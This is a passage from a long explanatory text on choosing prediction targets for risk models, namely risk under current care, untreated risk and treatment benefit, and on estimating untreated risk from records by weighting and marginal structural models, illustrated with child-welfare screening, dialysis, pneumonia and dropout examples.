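So the researchers looked outside their statistics and compared the models' scores with the successive decisions that county staff make about each family, from investigating to offering services to placing the child in another home. If the staff can recognize danger at all, families at the later stages should have higher scores. The model trained only on uninvestigated calls showed this pattern. The model trained on all calls gave high scores more often to families the county had not investigated than to any other group, including families whose children it had removed.

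They also measured how well each model picked out the removals, although neither had learned to predict them. The model trained on all calls had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the other model had an AUC of 0.62. The county investigated about half of its calls. If it had used the model trained on all calls to choose the same number, it would have missed nearly half of the children it later removed. With the other model, it would have investigated the calls about 73% of them.

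This is the best real example of the problem outside medicine, but part of the pattern may come from the county's use of new calls to measure harm. A child in foster care is presumably less likely to be the subject of a new call about the parents, however dangerous the home was. A neighbour who knows that a caseworker is already visiting may not call again, so fewer calls need not mean less harm. The check against staff decisions also depends on the staff's judgment, since a model that copied their prejudices would pass it.

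The model that predicts risk without an investigation seemed to fit black and white families differently when judged against recorded outcomes. The researchers attribute this to the county investigating black families more often, and after adjustment the model fitted both groups well. The model trained on all calls understated the risk for both. Coston and colleagues did not try the fairness corrections on these records because the recorded outcomes and error rates were already similar by race. Their evidence that equalising error rates can do harm therefore comes from their simulation.

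### Predicting the agency's own decision

The tool the county actually uses has a different target, which the county's Department of Human Services defines as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the call (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Workers use the score only for reports that the law lets them dismiss. Reports of abuse or severe neglect always lead to an investigation.

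In *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) object that predicting a child's removal from home means predicting what the agency itself will do. The county and the tool's designers treat removal as a sign that a child may be harmed. But removal also depends on where caseworkers and judges draw the line. If they remove children more readily from some families than from others where the danger is the same, the families they treat more strictly will get higher scores. In the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, the auditors argue that such design choices work as policy decisions. They say they sent the county and the designers a paper on their analysis and never received a response.

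The developers had, however, explained why they chose removal as the target. An earlier version of the tool also used a model that predicted repeat calls, meaning whether a child whose report the county had dismissed would be reported again within two years. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the developers preferred removal because repeat calls had a weaker link to serious abuse and neglect, the outcome that mattered most. An investigation on the Pulitzer Center's site reports a more general defence, that the tool can weed out meritless reports and help the agency correct its course.

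The argument about repeat calls is serious, and Coston and colleagues' results partly support it. Even their better model of repeat calls identified removals with an AUC of only 0.62, so the two outcomes measure rather different things. Getting a judge's order is also harder than making a phone call. But removals are a selective label, so they can't show the risk to a child whom nobody visits, and a call worker has to weigh that risk.

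Removal rates also depend on how much help families get. Suppose that, among investigated families with similar problems, 30% lose their children without support at home from the county and 10% lose them with it. In a district where 80% of these families get support, the recorded removal rate is 14%. In a district where 20% get it, the rate is 26%. A model trained on removals would rate the second district's families as nearly twice as dangerous, and a county that followed the model would send more investigators to them, although the families differ only in how much help the county gave them.

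## Which risk should the model be asked to predict?

Many of the errors described so far begin before anyone fits a model, when the developers don't decide which treatment the prediction should assume. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death in people on kidney dialysis, some of whom later receive a transplant. The developers of five models stopped following patients at the transplant, those of three counted deaths after it, and those of another three left transplanted patients out of the data. The developers of the remaining five did not report what they had done. A doctor who entered the same patient into all 16 models could get very different predictions without knowing that the models estimate different risks.

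### Four risks for one patient

In 2020 van Geloven and colleagues adapted a European Medicines Agency guideline on drug trials to describe four possible targets, or estimands, for such a model. An estimand is the exact quantity that a model should predict, including the treatment it assumes. The researchers illustrated the four with the records of 2,045 Dutch patients who began dialysis between 1997 and 2007. By the end of follow-up, 749 had received a kidney and 1,470 had died.

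A transplant may come years after the prediction, so the formulas use times as well as yes-or-no outcomes. Let D be the time until death, V the time until a transplant, and h the period that the prediction covers, here ten years. D(never) is the time until death if the patient never receives a transplant. Each probability is for people with the same features x. The last column gives the estimates for a patient aged 50 who is starting haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

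| Target | Formula | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with or without a transplant (the risk under current care) | P(D ≤ h) | 43% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first (a composite outcome) | P(min(D, V) ≤ h) | 95% |
| Death while still waiting for a transplant | P(D ≤ h and D < V) | 34% |
| Death if the patient never receives a transplant (the untreated risk) | P(D(never) ≤ h) | 59–62% |

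The model uses only the patient's age and type of dialysis, and its developers intended it as an illustration. The last row is a range because they estimated the untreated risk in four ways.

If 95% of such patients die or receive a kidney within ten years, and 34% die without receiving one, then about 61% receive a kidney. About 9% die after a transplant, since 43% die in total. The untreated risk exceeds the risk under current care by 16 to 19 points. By the gap formula, dividing this difference by the 61% who receive a kidney implies that a transplant lowers their ten-year risk by roughly 26 to 31 points. These figures are approximate because each target has its own model.

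The composite outcome is useful when treatment is a sign that the bad event was about to happen, as when surgeons reopen a blocked heart artery just before a heart attack. It can also help when a poor state of health is easier to recognize from the treatments it requires than to define directly. The "dire outcome" in the 2005 pneumonia study, which counted some admissions to intensive care, was partly a composite of this kind. The risk of dying while waiting is most useful where treatment is scarce, as with liver transplants.

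### Why the decision to start needs the untreated risk

Suppose the 50-year-old is deciding whether to have a transplant at all. The 43% is the risk in a group where about six in ten patients will get one. A patient who refused a transplant because they mistook the 43% for the risk of staying on dialysis would face a risk of about 60%. The 34% is even more misleading, because many patients received a kidney before they could die waiting. The 95% combines a very bad outcome, death, with a very good one, transplant. In the Dutch data it was nearly the same for patients aged 50 and 70, because the younger ones were less likely to die and more likely to get a transplant.

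Van Geloven and colleagues conclude that only the untreated risk can inform the decision to start treatment. The other risks depend on how often doctors treated similar patients in the past, so predictions of them become wrong when decisions change, and changing decisions is the reason to use a model. The untreated risk doesn't depend on past treatment rates, so it can carry over to a hospital that treats more or fewer of these patients.

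All four risks also apply to the invented hospital. Ward deaths count as deaths before treatment, and every admission to intensive care counts towards the composite.

| Target | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| Death or intensive care | 92% | 17.2% |
| Death without reaching intensive care | 2% | 7.2% |
| Untreated risk | 20% | 8% |

A hospital that allocated its intensive care places by the risk of death without reaching intensive care would make the same mistake as one that used the recorded risk, and the scores would look more convincing. The composite correctly ranks the asthma patients first here, but only because doctors sent most of them to intensive care. If doctors had sent 90% of patients with some harmless condition, the composite would have ranked those patients just as highly.

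Treatment guidelines often don't specify which risk a model should predict. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2021) describes British guidance that doctors should consider statins for anyone whose QRISK score is above 10%. Offering treatment to people at high risk implicitly assumes that the score is their risk without treatment (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, *Invited Commentary*, 2021), but the QRISK3 score is not that risk.

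### When the person at highest risk gains least

The untreated risk measures how much danger a patient is in, but a doctor also needs to know how much of that danger the treatment would remove. For people with features x:

benefit = P(Y(0) = 1 | x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | x)

The benefit of treatment can't be larger than the untreated risk, so a patient with an untreated risk of 1% can gain at most one percentage point. A patient with a high untreated risk may gain a lot or nothing.

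Suppose that 1,000 of the invented hospital's 9,000 patients without asthma are very frail, and that intensive care helps them little. The rates below keep the averages for the 9,000 at 8% on the ward and 4% in intensive care.

| | With asthma | Frail | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Risk on the ward | 20% | 32% | 5% |
| Risk in intensive care | 5% | 30% | 0.75% |
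| Benefit of intensive care | 15 points | 2 points | 4.25 points |

The frail patients are in the most danger but benefit least from treatment. If the hospital fills its 1,800 places by untreated risk, it takes all the frail patients and 800 of those with asthma, and 780 of the 10,000 patients die. If it fills them by benefit, it takes all the asthma patients and 800 of the others, and 736 die. Under the doctors' usual practice 749 died, so filling places by untreated risk would lead to 31 more deaths, even if the model predicted that risk perfectly.

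Separating out the frail patients also removes the reversal in the recorded risks, which are now 31.8% for frail patients, 6.5% for those with asthma and 4.6% for the others. The recorded and untreated risks now rank the three groups in the same order, so changing the target from recorded to untreated risk would not save any more patients.

Ranking people by untreated risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit when treatment removes the same proportion of everyone's risk. This includes treatments that prevent the outcome completely, as jail does with missed court dates, because the benefit then equals the untreated risk. Clinicians sometimes have trial evidence that a drug reduces risk by a similar proportion in many kinds of patient, and can then estimate the benefit by multiplying that proportion by the untreated risk. The assumption that the proportion is the same for everyone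 needs checking for each treatment.

A model that predicts only the benefit of treatment also leaves out the risks themselves, which matter to patients. A treatment that lowers the risk from 32% to 30% and one that lowers it from 3% to 1% both reduce it by two percentage points, but a person might accept an unpleasant treatment in one case and refuse it in the other. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that developers predict the outcome under each option the doctor is considering, an approach known as prediction under intervention. The patient can then see both risks, and the difference between them is the benefit.

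Models often predict risk under only one of the treatment options. The same paper cites a review of 58 studies that predicted death in patients on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had been put on the machine, although the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Their data could show which patients tend to die on the machine, but a doctor deciding whether to connect someone also needs to know that person's risk without it.

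When a model predicts the risk under each option, an error in either prediction becomes an error in the estimated benefit. This happened when the British liver scheme overestimated how long cancer patients would survive without a transplant. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025) warns that simply comparing a model's predictions with and without treatment can give a wrong estimate of the benefit because of confounding. Confounding made blood pressure drugs look harmful in the PREDICT model. Estimating the two risks therefore requires stronger assumptions than predicting the recorded outcome.

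### Several possible treatments

When an institution can offer more than one kind of help, it also has to decide which kind each person needs. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem mathematically. In one example, a college wants more of its first-year students to return for a second year. Some students work too many hours at a paid job and need financial aid, and others haven't learned enough calculus and need tutoring.

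In the simplest version of their model, a student can have a job problem, a calculus problem or both, and returns only with neither. Suppose each problem independently affects a quarter of the students. Of every 160 students, 90 have no problem, 30 have only the job problem, 30 have only the calculus problem and 10 have both. The college can fix one problem per student, at a cost equal to half the value of keeping a student. It can pay for only one kind of measurement.

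| What the college measures | Best use of it | Students kept | Cost, in students | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the student will leave (a perfect forecast) | Tutor all 70 who would leave | 30 | 35 | −5, so better to do nothing |
| Whether the student works too many hours | Give aid to all 40 who do | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Whether calculus is the student's only problem | Tutor those 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

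The measurement that best predicts who will leave is the least useful for deciding what to do. In this model, nobody gets help before the college makes its forecast, so the forecast perfectly predicts the untreated outcome. But the college still can't tell from it which students need tutoring and which need money.

Liu and colleagues proved that in models of this type, with yes-or-no problems and outcomes, a perfect forecast is the best single measurement whatever the action costs only if one action would produce the good outcome for everybody. Jail meets this condition because it prevents every defendant from missing a court date, but intensive care doesn't because it can't save every patient with pneumonia. Liu and colleagues call the most useful measurements pivotal, because they identify people for whom one particular action would be enough to produce the good outcome. Their real-world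 example is the Pell grant, American federal aid that identifies students who are poor but in good academic standing, so more money may be all they need.

The proof assumes that the college knows how each problem affects the outcome and can measure anything it chooses. Real colleges have neither advantage, and Liu and colleagues did not test the result on data. But these assumptions don't make the forecast look worse than it would be in practice, because the theorem allows the forecast to be perfect, and a less accurate forecast of who will leave would be even less useful.

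### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's experience with a similar forecast shows how much an accurate ranking can achieve. From 2012, the state gave schools a score for each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, calculated from more than 40 features. Schools could concentrate on the roughly 11% of pupils labelled "high risk". *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils who received scores in eighth grade.

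The model ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared otherwise nearly identical pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. Those just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate than those just outside it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all.

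Perdomo and colleagues then trained a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average test scores. Of the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of the 11% chosen by a model that also used individual records. The model with individual records was therefore better at finding future dropouts. But the researchers argue that raising each pupil's chance of graduating by about five percentage points would add as many graduates in either group, because few pupils in either were almost certain to graduate anyway. The pupils chosen by the first model also had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help.

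That argument is about benefit, which nobody has measured for individual pupils. Perdomo and colleagues looked for differences in effect between some groups, such as pupils from poorer families, and found none, but their estimates were so uncertain that they could have missed a large difference. The study supports the claim that better prediction doesn't necessarily produce better outcomes, but it doesn't show which pupils the schools should have helped. Choosing by school can also miss a struggling pupil at a good school.

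Perdomo and colleagues note that warning systems like this one assume that a pupil's need for help depends on the chance of graduating without it. The scores instead estimate the risk under current care, because they came from records of earlier pupils, some of whom had received help. The two risks probably differ little in Wisconsin, because a benefit of about five points is small compared with the gap between high-risk and low-risk pupils. Nobody could calculate the difference, however, because the state did not systematically record how schools responded to the scores (Liu and colleagues, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). Schools also had no detailed instructions for acting on a score.

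### What the risk under current care is good for

In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) reply to other psychiatrists and reject as "overstated and misleading" the conclusion that any non-causal model may be futile or harmful. They argue that clinical prediction models aim to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, and that the predictors need not be causes of it.

They are right about many uses. A patient who asks "What is likely to happen to me?" usually wants to know what will happen with the care people normally get. For the 50-year-old on dialysis, the answer is 43%, and quoting 60% would be needlessly frightening if a transplant is likely. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest using ordinary models when offering psychological support and planning care.

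Managers need the same kind of forecast. If the invented hospital keeps treating patients as it does now, it should expect 749 deaths among its next 10,000 pneumonia patients, whereas adding up the untreated risks would give 920. To plan beds, it also needs the probability that each patient will go to intensive care. In the Dutch example, a planner can similarly use the composite outcome to work out how many people will still need dialysis in ten years.

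A high risk under current care can also show that usual care is failing. About 32% of the frail patients in the invented hospital die, even though doctors send some of them to intensive care. The hospital might look for a better treatment, or talk to these patients about what they want from their remaining time. The score doesn't show that more intensive care would help them, and in this example it would hardly help. Acting on a low score is more dangerous, as the asthma patients' score of 6.5% showed.

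All these uses depend on care continuing roughly as it did in the records. This is often a reasonable assumption for treatments the decision doesn't concern. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend choosing the target separately for each treatment. A model that helps doctors decide on statins should predict the risk without statins, but the prediction can still reflect the usual use of blood pressure drugs.

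### When "no treatment" is not a real option

In the invented hospital, "untreated" has meant a bed on an ordinary ward, where patients still receive antibiotics and oxygen. No doctor would leave a patient with severe pneumonia without any treatment, so a hospital has no records from which to estimate that risk. Comparing intensive care with no treatment at all would also make it look more useful than it is, because the difference would include the benefit of the antibiotics. Developers should compare a treatment with the care people would otherwise receive.

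The alternative may also change with time. A patient sent to the ward today can move to intensive care tomorrow if their breathing gets worse. The doctor is then choosing between intensive care now and a ward bed with the option of a later move, which is probably safer than a ward bed without that option. The 50-year-old on dialysis has a similar choice if a surgeon offers a poor-quality kidney. The 59–62% risk applies to someone who never gets a transplant, but a patient who refuses this kidney stays on the list and may receive a better one. The risk for that patient is probably lower than 60%, and none of the four figures gives it.

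Developers can handle such cases by predicting the outcome under a rule for treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes prediction under intervention as estimating a patient's outcome under a specific treatment strategy, such as moving the patient to intensive care if their oxygen falls below a certain level. Van Geloven and colleagues note that a developer could also ask what would happen if treatment began after a year. The risk under current care is the same kind of target, with the rule "treat as doctors did in the past", and so is the untreated risk.

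Outside medicine, the alternative to detaining someone might be release with monitoring, and the alternative to investigating a family might be offering it help. If a county estimates the risk "without an investigation" from families who received other services, it is estimating the risk with those services in place.

Some statisticians object to predicting outcomes in a world without a treatment because this relies on strong, untestable assumptions. They prefer to "stick to this world", in a phrase that van Geloven and colleagues quote. The objection is strong when nobody will ever face the imagined world, such as pneumonia without antibiotics, but weaker for a ward bed, which doctors choose for some patients every day. Doctors who use a prediction of risk under current care to change treatment also make an untestable assumption, that the risk will stay the same when the treatment changes.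 Van Geloven and colleagues reply that the intended use should determine which risk the model predicts, and that developers should calculate how much the predictions would change if the assumptions were wrong.

### Matching the target to the decision

The risk after stopping a treatment should be a separate prediction target. A person who stops a drug after ten years may differ from someone who never took it, because the drug may have prevented damage or the body may have adapted to it. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore ask developers to distinguish people who already use a treatment from those who start it at the time of the prediction or later.

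| Decision | What the model should predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start a treatment | The risk if it starts now, and the risk under the real alternative | Intensive care today, or a ward bed with a later move if needed |
| Stop a treatment | For people already receiving it, the risk if they continue and the risk if they stop | Blood pressure drugs |
| Ration scarce places | The benefit of a place, which is the difference between the risk without it and the risk with it | 1,800 intensive care places |
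| Inform a person | The risk under current care, and the risk without treatment if the person is thinking of refusing it | 43% with the usual chance of a transplant, 59–62% with none |
| Plan beds or staff | The risk under current care, and the probability that each person will receive the treatment | Pneumonia patients next winter |
| Release a defendant | The risk if released on stated conditions, and the risk if detained, over the same fixed period from the decision | New offences within two years |

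A court concerned only with missed court dates needs to predict just a defendant's risk if released. A court concerned about later offences also needs to predict the risk if detained, and both predictions need to cover a period long enough to include the time after people leave jail.

The treatment is only part of the target. Van Geloven and colleagues also ask developers to state the population, the outcome, the period that the prediction covers and the moment at which someone makes it. A developer at the invented hospital could put all of this into one sentence:

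"When an adult arrives at this hospital with pneumonia, the model estimates the probability of death within 30 days under each of two plans. Under the first, the patient receives intensive care from the first day. Under the second, the patient receives antibiotics and oxygen on an ordinary ward and moves to intensive care only if breathing fails. Both estimates assume all other care is as the hospital provided it in 2025."

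## How can the risk without treatment be estimated when most high-risk people were treated?

The invented hospital's records show what happens on a ward for only 100 of the 1,000 asthma patients. Doctors tend to treat the people they worry about, so the data usually include the fewest untreated examples of the patients whose untreated risk matters most.

### Adding a column for the treatment

Developers often add treatment to the model as a feature. The doctor then enters "no" for a new patient and reads the result as the risk without treatment. This works in the invented hospital, where a model that includes asthma, intensive care and the combination of the two learns a risk of 20% for an asthma patient on the ward. But it works only because the doctors there in effect chose at random which patients within each group went to intensive care.

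Real doctors have reasons for treating some patients and not others, and those reasons can also affect the patients' risk. PREDICT estimated a woman's risk as 8% off blood pressure drugs and 11% on them. The 8% is the risk for similar women who were not taking the drugs. According to Van Geloven and colleagues, it would also be her own risk after stopping only if the model's other features accounted for everything that affects both drug use and heart disease, and none of those features was a consequence of the drugs, as a lowered blood pressure is.

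How people entered the data also matters. Suppose that a phone app for tracking COVID-19 attracts people who exercise little and people who feel ill. Users who exercise are then more likely than other users to have joined because they felt ill, so exercise will seem to raise the risk of infection among users. Developers usually choose features to improve accuracy, so few models meet all these conditions.

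### Keeping only one group

Dropping the treated patients from the data has the same weakness. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a PREDICT model trained only on people not taking the drugs would again have given the woman a risk of about 8%.

Other developers keep only treated patients, as in the 58 studies of heart-lung support. According to *Clinical decision support for ExtraCorporeal Membrane Oxygenation*, those models used measurements from shortly before or after the start of treatment. A doctor who is still deciding whether to treat doesn't yet have the later measurements. The developers of EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery, also used only patients who had the operation, but others suggested using the model to decide whether to operate.

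### Correcting the model by hand

Someone who knows that a pattern is misleading can also change the model directly. Besides deleting or redrawing the asthma graph, Caruana and colleagues mention retraining without the asthma patients or recording all of them as having died. In the invented hospital, retraining without them would give asthma patients the other group's recorded risk of 7.6%, still far below 20%. Recording them all as having died would give 100%, and Caruana and colleagues concede that this method confuses care with death.

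Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe a tool that lets doctors edit such graphs. A team that included a physician used it to delete the effect of asthma from the model of the 14,199 Pittsburgh patients. *GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper on the tool, reports that this edit moves the asthma score from −0.2 to 0. Scores are in log-odds, so the edit multiplies the odds of death by e^0.2, or about 1.22, which raises a 10% risk to about 12%. In the invented hospital, raising asthma patients' risk from 6.5% to 20% would take an increase of about 1.3 in log-odds. Wang and colleagues call their deletion conservative and say that further experiments are needed to find out whether asthma should raise the score.

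Even after a feature is deleted, a model can also pick up its signal from a related feature. Wheezing, for example, is among the 46 Pittsburgh features. Suppose 80% of the invented hospital's asthma patients wheeze, compared with 5% of its other patients. If the developers remove asthma and retrain, the model can still use wheezing as a partial substitute for asthma.

| | Wheezing | Not wheezing |
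|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,250 | 8,750 |
| Recorded risk | 6.9% | 7.6% |
| Untreated risk | 15.7% | 8.3% |

Like the old model, the new one gives the group at greater risk the lower score. Wang and colleagues' tool lists the features most strongly associated with the people an edit affects, so a careful user might notice the wheezing. The user would still have to decide how much to change the graph for wheezing. The tool reports how each edit affects accuracy measured against the recorded outcomes, so a correct edit can lower the reported accuracy.

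Different editors may also make different changes. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model of loan repayment that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought the other features would account for inexperience and the other because they thought people shouldn't get lower scores for having no debt.

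*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests the alternative of adding a feature that correlates strongly with asthma and retraining, after which asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. In the invented hospital, a column for intensive care has this effect because asthma patients die more often than others both in intensive care and on the ward. But the doctor then has to enter a value for the new column, which brings back the problem with PREDICT.

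### What the records must satisfy

To estimate the untreated risk from records, an analyst needs three assumptions.

Consistency requires the recorded treatment to be the one the prediction refers to. If some of the 100 asthma patients on the ward had refused antibiotics, the group's 20% death rate would not be the risk under ordinary ward care, which includes antibiotics.

There must also be no unmeasured confounding, which means that among people with the same recorded features, those who received the treatment must have had the same untreated risk, on average, as those who did not. The records can't confirm this, so an analyst can only calculate how much the estimate would change if it were false. If the 900 asthma patients in intensive care had an untreated risk of 30%, the risk for the whole group would be 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 29%. If they had an untreated risk of 10%, the risk for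 the whole group would be 11%.

Finally, every kind of person in question must have had some chance of each treatment, a condition called positivity. Analysts can partly check it by counting how many people in each group received each treatment. But adding features to remove confounding divides people into finer groups, which makes it more likely that some contain no untreated people.

### Letting the untreated patients stand in for everyone

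Inverse probability weighting counts each untreated person several times, to represent similar people whom doctors treated. The weight is one divided by the probability of going untreated:

weight = 1 / P(T = 0 | x)

One in ten asthma patients stayed on the ward, so each patient who stayed gets a weight of 10. These 100 patients count as 1,000 and their 20 deaths as 200, so the estimated risk is 20%. Nine in ten patients without asthma stayed on the ward, so each of them gets a weight of 1.11, and their 648 deaths count as 720 among 9,000 patients, or 8%. The two groups together have 920 deaths among 10,000 patients, a risk of 9.2%. The unweighted death rate on the ward was only 8.1% because asthma patients were underrepresented there.

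Within the asthma group, weighting has so far given the same answer as looking only at the ward patients. It becomes more useful when doctors base treatment decisions on something the final model will leave out. Suppose half of the asthma patients are severely ill, and doctors keep fewer of them on the ward.

| Asthma patients | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 500 |
| Stayed on the ward | 25 | 75 |
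| Died on the ward | 8 (32%) | 6 (8%) |
| Weight | 20 | 6.67 |
| Deaths after weighting | 160 | 40 |

Of the 100 ward patients, 14 died, so a model trained only on them would predict 14%. The weighted figure is 200 deaths among 1,000, or 20%, which is the true risk for the group. Weighting requires the hospital to have recorded severity in the old data, but a doctor using the model doesn't need to know a new patient's severity, which helps when the score is needed before test results arrive. Without the severity records, the analyst would have got 14%, and nothing in the data would have shown that it was wrong.

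### When every patient was treated

The estimate gets less certain as doctors treat more of the group. The true ward risk is 20% in every row of this table, and the recorded deaths match it exactly. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval.

| Asthma patients sent to intensive care | Left on the ward | Weight | Ward deaths | Plausible range for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
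| 980 | 20 | 50 | 4 | 6% to 44% |
| 995 | 5 | 200 | 1 | 1% to 72% |
| 1,000 | 0 | cannot be calculated | none | no estimate |

With all 1,000 in intensive care, 50 would die. If intensive care never kills anyone who would have lived on the ward, the risk of death on the ward is at least 5%, but the records contain nothing to narrow it further. The Pittsburgh project had this problem because its first database held only patients in hospital.

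Many models will estimate the risk without treatment even when few or no high-risk patients went untreated. For example, a logistic regression with one feature for asthma and one for intensive care assumes that intensive care multiplies everybody's odds of death by the same factor. Among patients without asthma, intensive care lowers the odds from 0.087 to 0.042, a factor of 0.48. The asthma patients' odds in intensive care are 50 / 950 = 0.053, so the model divides by 0.48 and predicts ward odds of 0.11, a risk of 9.9%. The true risk is 20%. The model underestimates it because intensive care helps asthma patients more than it helps the others, and an analyst would notice the problem only by checking how many asthma patients had been on the ward.

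### Treatment that starts after the prediction

Another difficulty with ten-year predictions is treatment drop-in, where people start a treatment during the ten years, as some people in the QRISK3 data did with statins.

Suppose a clinic predicts two-year risk for 1,000 people, none of whom takes a preventive drug. In the first year, 100 have a heart attack. Of the other 900, 300 now have higher cholesterol and a 20% risk in the second year without the drug, while the remaining 600 have a 5% risk. Doctors then prescribe the drug to 200 people in each group, and it halves their risk. Without the drug, 100 + 60 + 30 = 190 people would have had a heart attack within two years, a risk of 19%.

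| What the analyst does | Calculation | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the drug | 165 heart attacks among 1,000 | 16.5% |
| Keeps only people who never started it | 140 among 600 | 23.3% |
| Stops following people when they start it | 1 − 0.9 × 0.92 | 17.2% |
| Does the same, but weights those who remain | 1 − 0.9 × 0.90 | 19% |

Keeping only people who never started the drug gives too high a risk estimate here. Everyone who had a heart attack in the first year stays in the data because they had no time to start the drug, while 400 people who got through that year are excluded because they later started it. This is a form of immortal time bias. The estimate can also be too low, because people who stay untreated tend to be those who have stayed healthy.

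Because of that second effect, it isn't enough to stop following people when they start the drug. In the second year, 40 of the 500 people still off it have a heart attack, or 8%, but the risk for all 900 without the drug would have been 10%. The weights correct this. A third of the people with raised cholesterol stayed off the drug, so each of them counts three times. Two thirds of the others stayed off it, so each of them counts 1.5 times. The 20 heart attacks in each group then count as 60 and 30, a total of 90, which is 10% of 900.

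### Marginal structural models

Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, turned this kind of weighting into a general method for building risk models. The method estimates a patient's risk if they never take the drug, not just if they don't start today.

Let X₀ be the features at the time of prediction, X₁, X₂ and so on their later values, and A₀, A₁ and so on whether the person takes the drug at each time. The method first gives every person a weight, which is a product over all the times k:

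weight = product of P(A_k | earlier treatment, X₀) / P(A_k | earlier treatment, X₀, …, X_k)

Both probabilities are for the treatment the person actually had at that time. The denominator takes the person's updated health into account and the numerator doesn't, so people whose treatment was unlikely given their change in health count for more. In the clinic, 500 of the 900 people stayed off the drug in the second year, a probability of 0.56. For people with raised cholesterol the probability was 0.33, so their weight is 0.56 / 0.33 = 1.67. For the others it was 0.67, so their weight is 0.56 / 0.67 = 0.83. The weights add up to 500, the number who stayed off the drug, and again give a risk of 10%.

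Next, the analyst fits a regression to the weighted data, with X₀ and the whole course of treatment as features. Setting every A_k to 0 gives the risk without the drug, and setting every A_k to 1 gives the risk with continuous treatment. The analyst leaves out later cholesterol because a doctor can't know it when making the prediction, and including it would hide any benefit the drug achieves by lowering cholesterol.

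Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with one risk factor, one treatment and two points in time. They ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 people for each setting. Treatment at either time halved the odds of the bad outcome, which happened to 20% of people. In one scenario, half of the people were on treatment at each time, and the odds of being treated doubled with each one-unit rise in the risk factor. They then applied each model to 100,000 new, untreated people and counted how many would qualify if doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 40%.

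| Model | People above the 40% threshold |
|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Trained only on people untreated at the start | 14.9% |
| Includes treatment at the start as a feature | 15.1% |
| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

These figures come from the setting in which treatment did not change the later risk factor. The marginal structural model predicted the untreated risk well, so the researchers used it as the reference. By that reference, a model that ignored treatment found only about a tenth of the people who qualified. The errors were smaller when only 20% of people were treated. All four models ranked untreated people in the same order because each used the same single risk factor, so they differed only in the size of their scores.

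The simulation shows how much treatment drop-in can matter, but it favours the method because the researchers generated the data with every confounder recorded. They say unmeasured confounding is a significant threat in real health records. They also note that people take statins for an average of 18 months, so few patients will match a prediction that assumes ten years of continuous treatment.

Sperrin and colleagues also consider simpler ways to handle drop-in. Developers could use records from before the treatment existed, but medicine has changed since then. They could follow a very large number of people for a short time, but doctors want to know the long-term risk, and extending a short-term risk to ten years requires strong assumptions. Or they could correct the recorded rates using an estimate of the drug's effect, usually from a trial.

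### Taking the effect of treatment from a trial

A trial can help estimate the risk without treatment even when every patient in the records was treated. Suppose that all 1,000 asthma patients went to intensive care, where 5% died, and that a trial in asthma patients found that intensive care cuts the risk of death by three quarters. The estimated risk of death on the ward is then 5% / 0.25 = 20%.

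The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the trial's patients match the patients it is applied to. A trial of all the hospital's pneumonia patients would have found death rates of 9.2% on the ward and 4.1% in intensive care, a reduction of 55%. Applying that reduction to the asthma patients gives an estimated ward risk of 11%, a little over half the true figure.

The estimate must also suit the model's features, because an odds ratio can change with the features in the model even when the trial has no confounding. Suppose a treatment multiplies every patient's odds of death by 0.25. Half of the patients have mild disease and an untreated risk of 20%, and the other half have severe disease and an untreated risk of 80%. Their risks with treatment are 5.9% and 50%. On average, the risk falls from 50% to 27.9%, which is an odds ratio of 0.39. A trial report would typically give 0.39, but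 0.25 is the right one for a model that already includes severity.

In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to heart disease with British records of 4 million people. They learned most of the model from the records but fixed the effect of blood pressure drugs at a value from a review of trials. In their example, Jane is 65 and has diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. She starts the drugs and returns three months later with a pressure of 120.

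| Model | Ten-year risk at the first visit, off → on the drugs | At the second visit, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the drugs' effect from the records | 15.3% → 17.7% | |
| Fixes the drugs' effect from trials | 17.3% → 12.8% | 15.0% → 11.1% |
| Also uses blood pressure from before the drugs | 17.5% → 13.0% | 17.5% → 13.0% |

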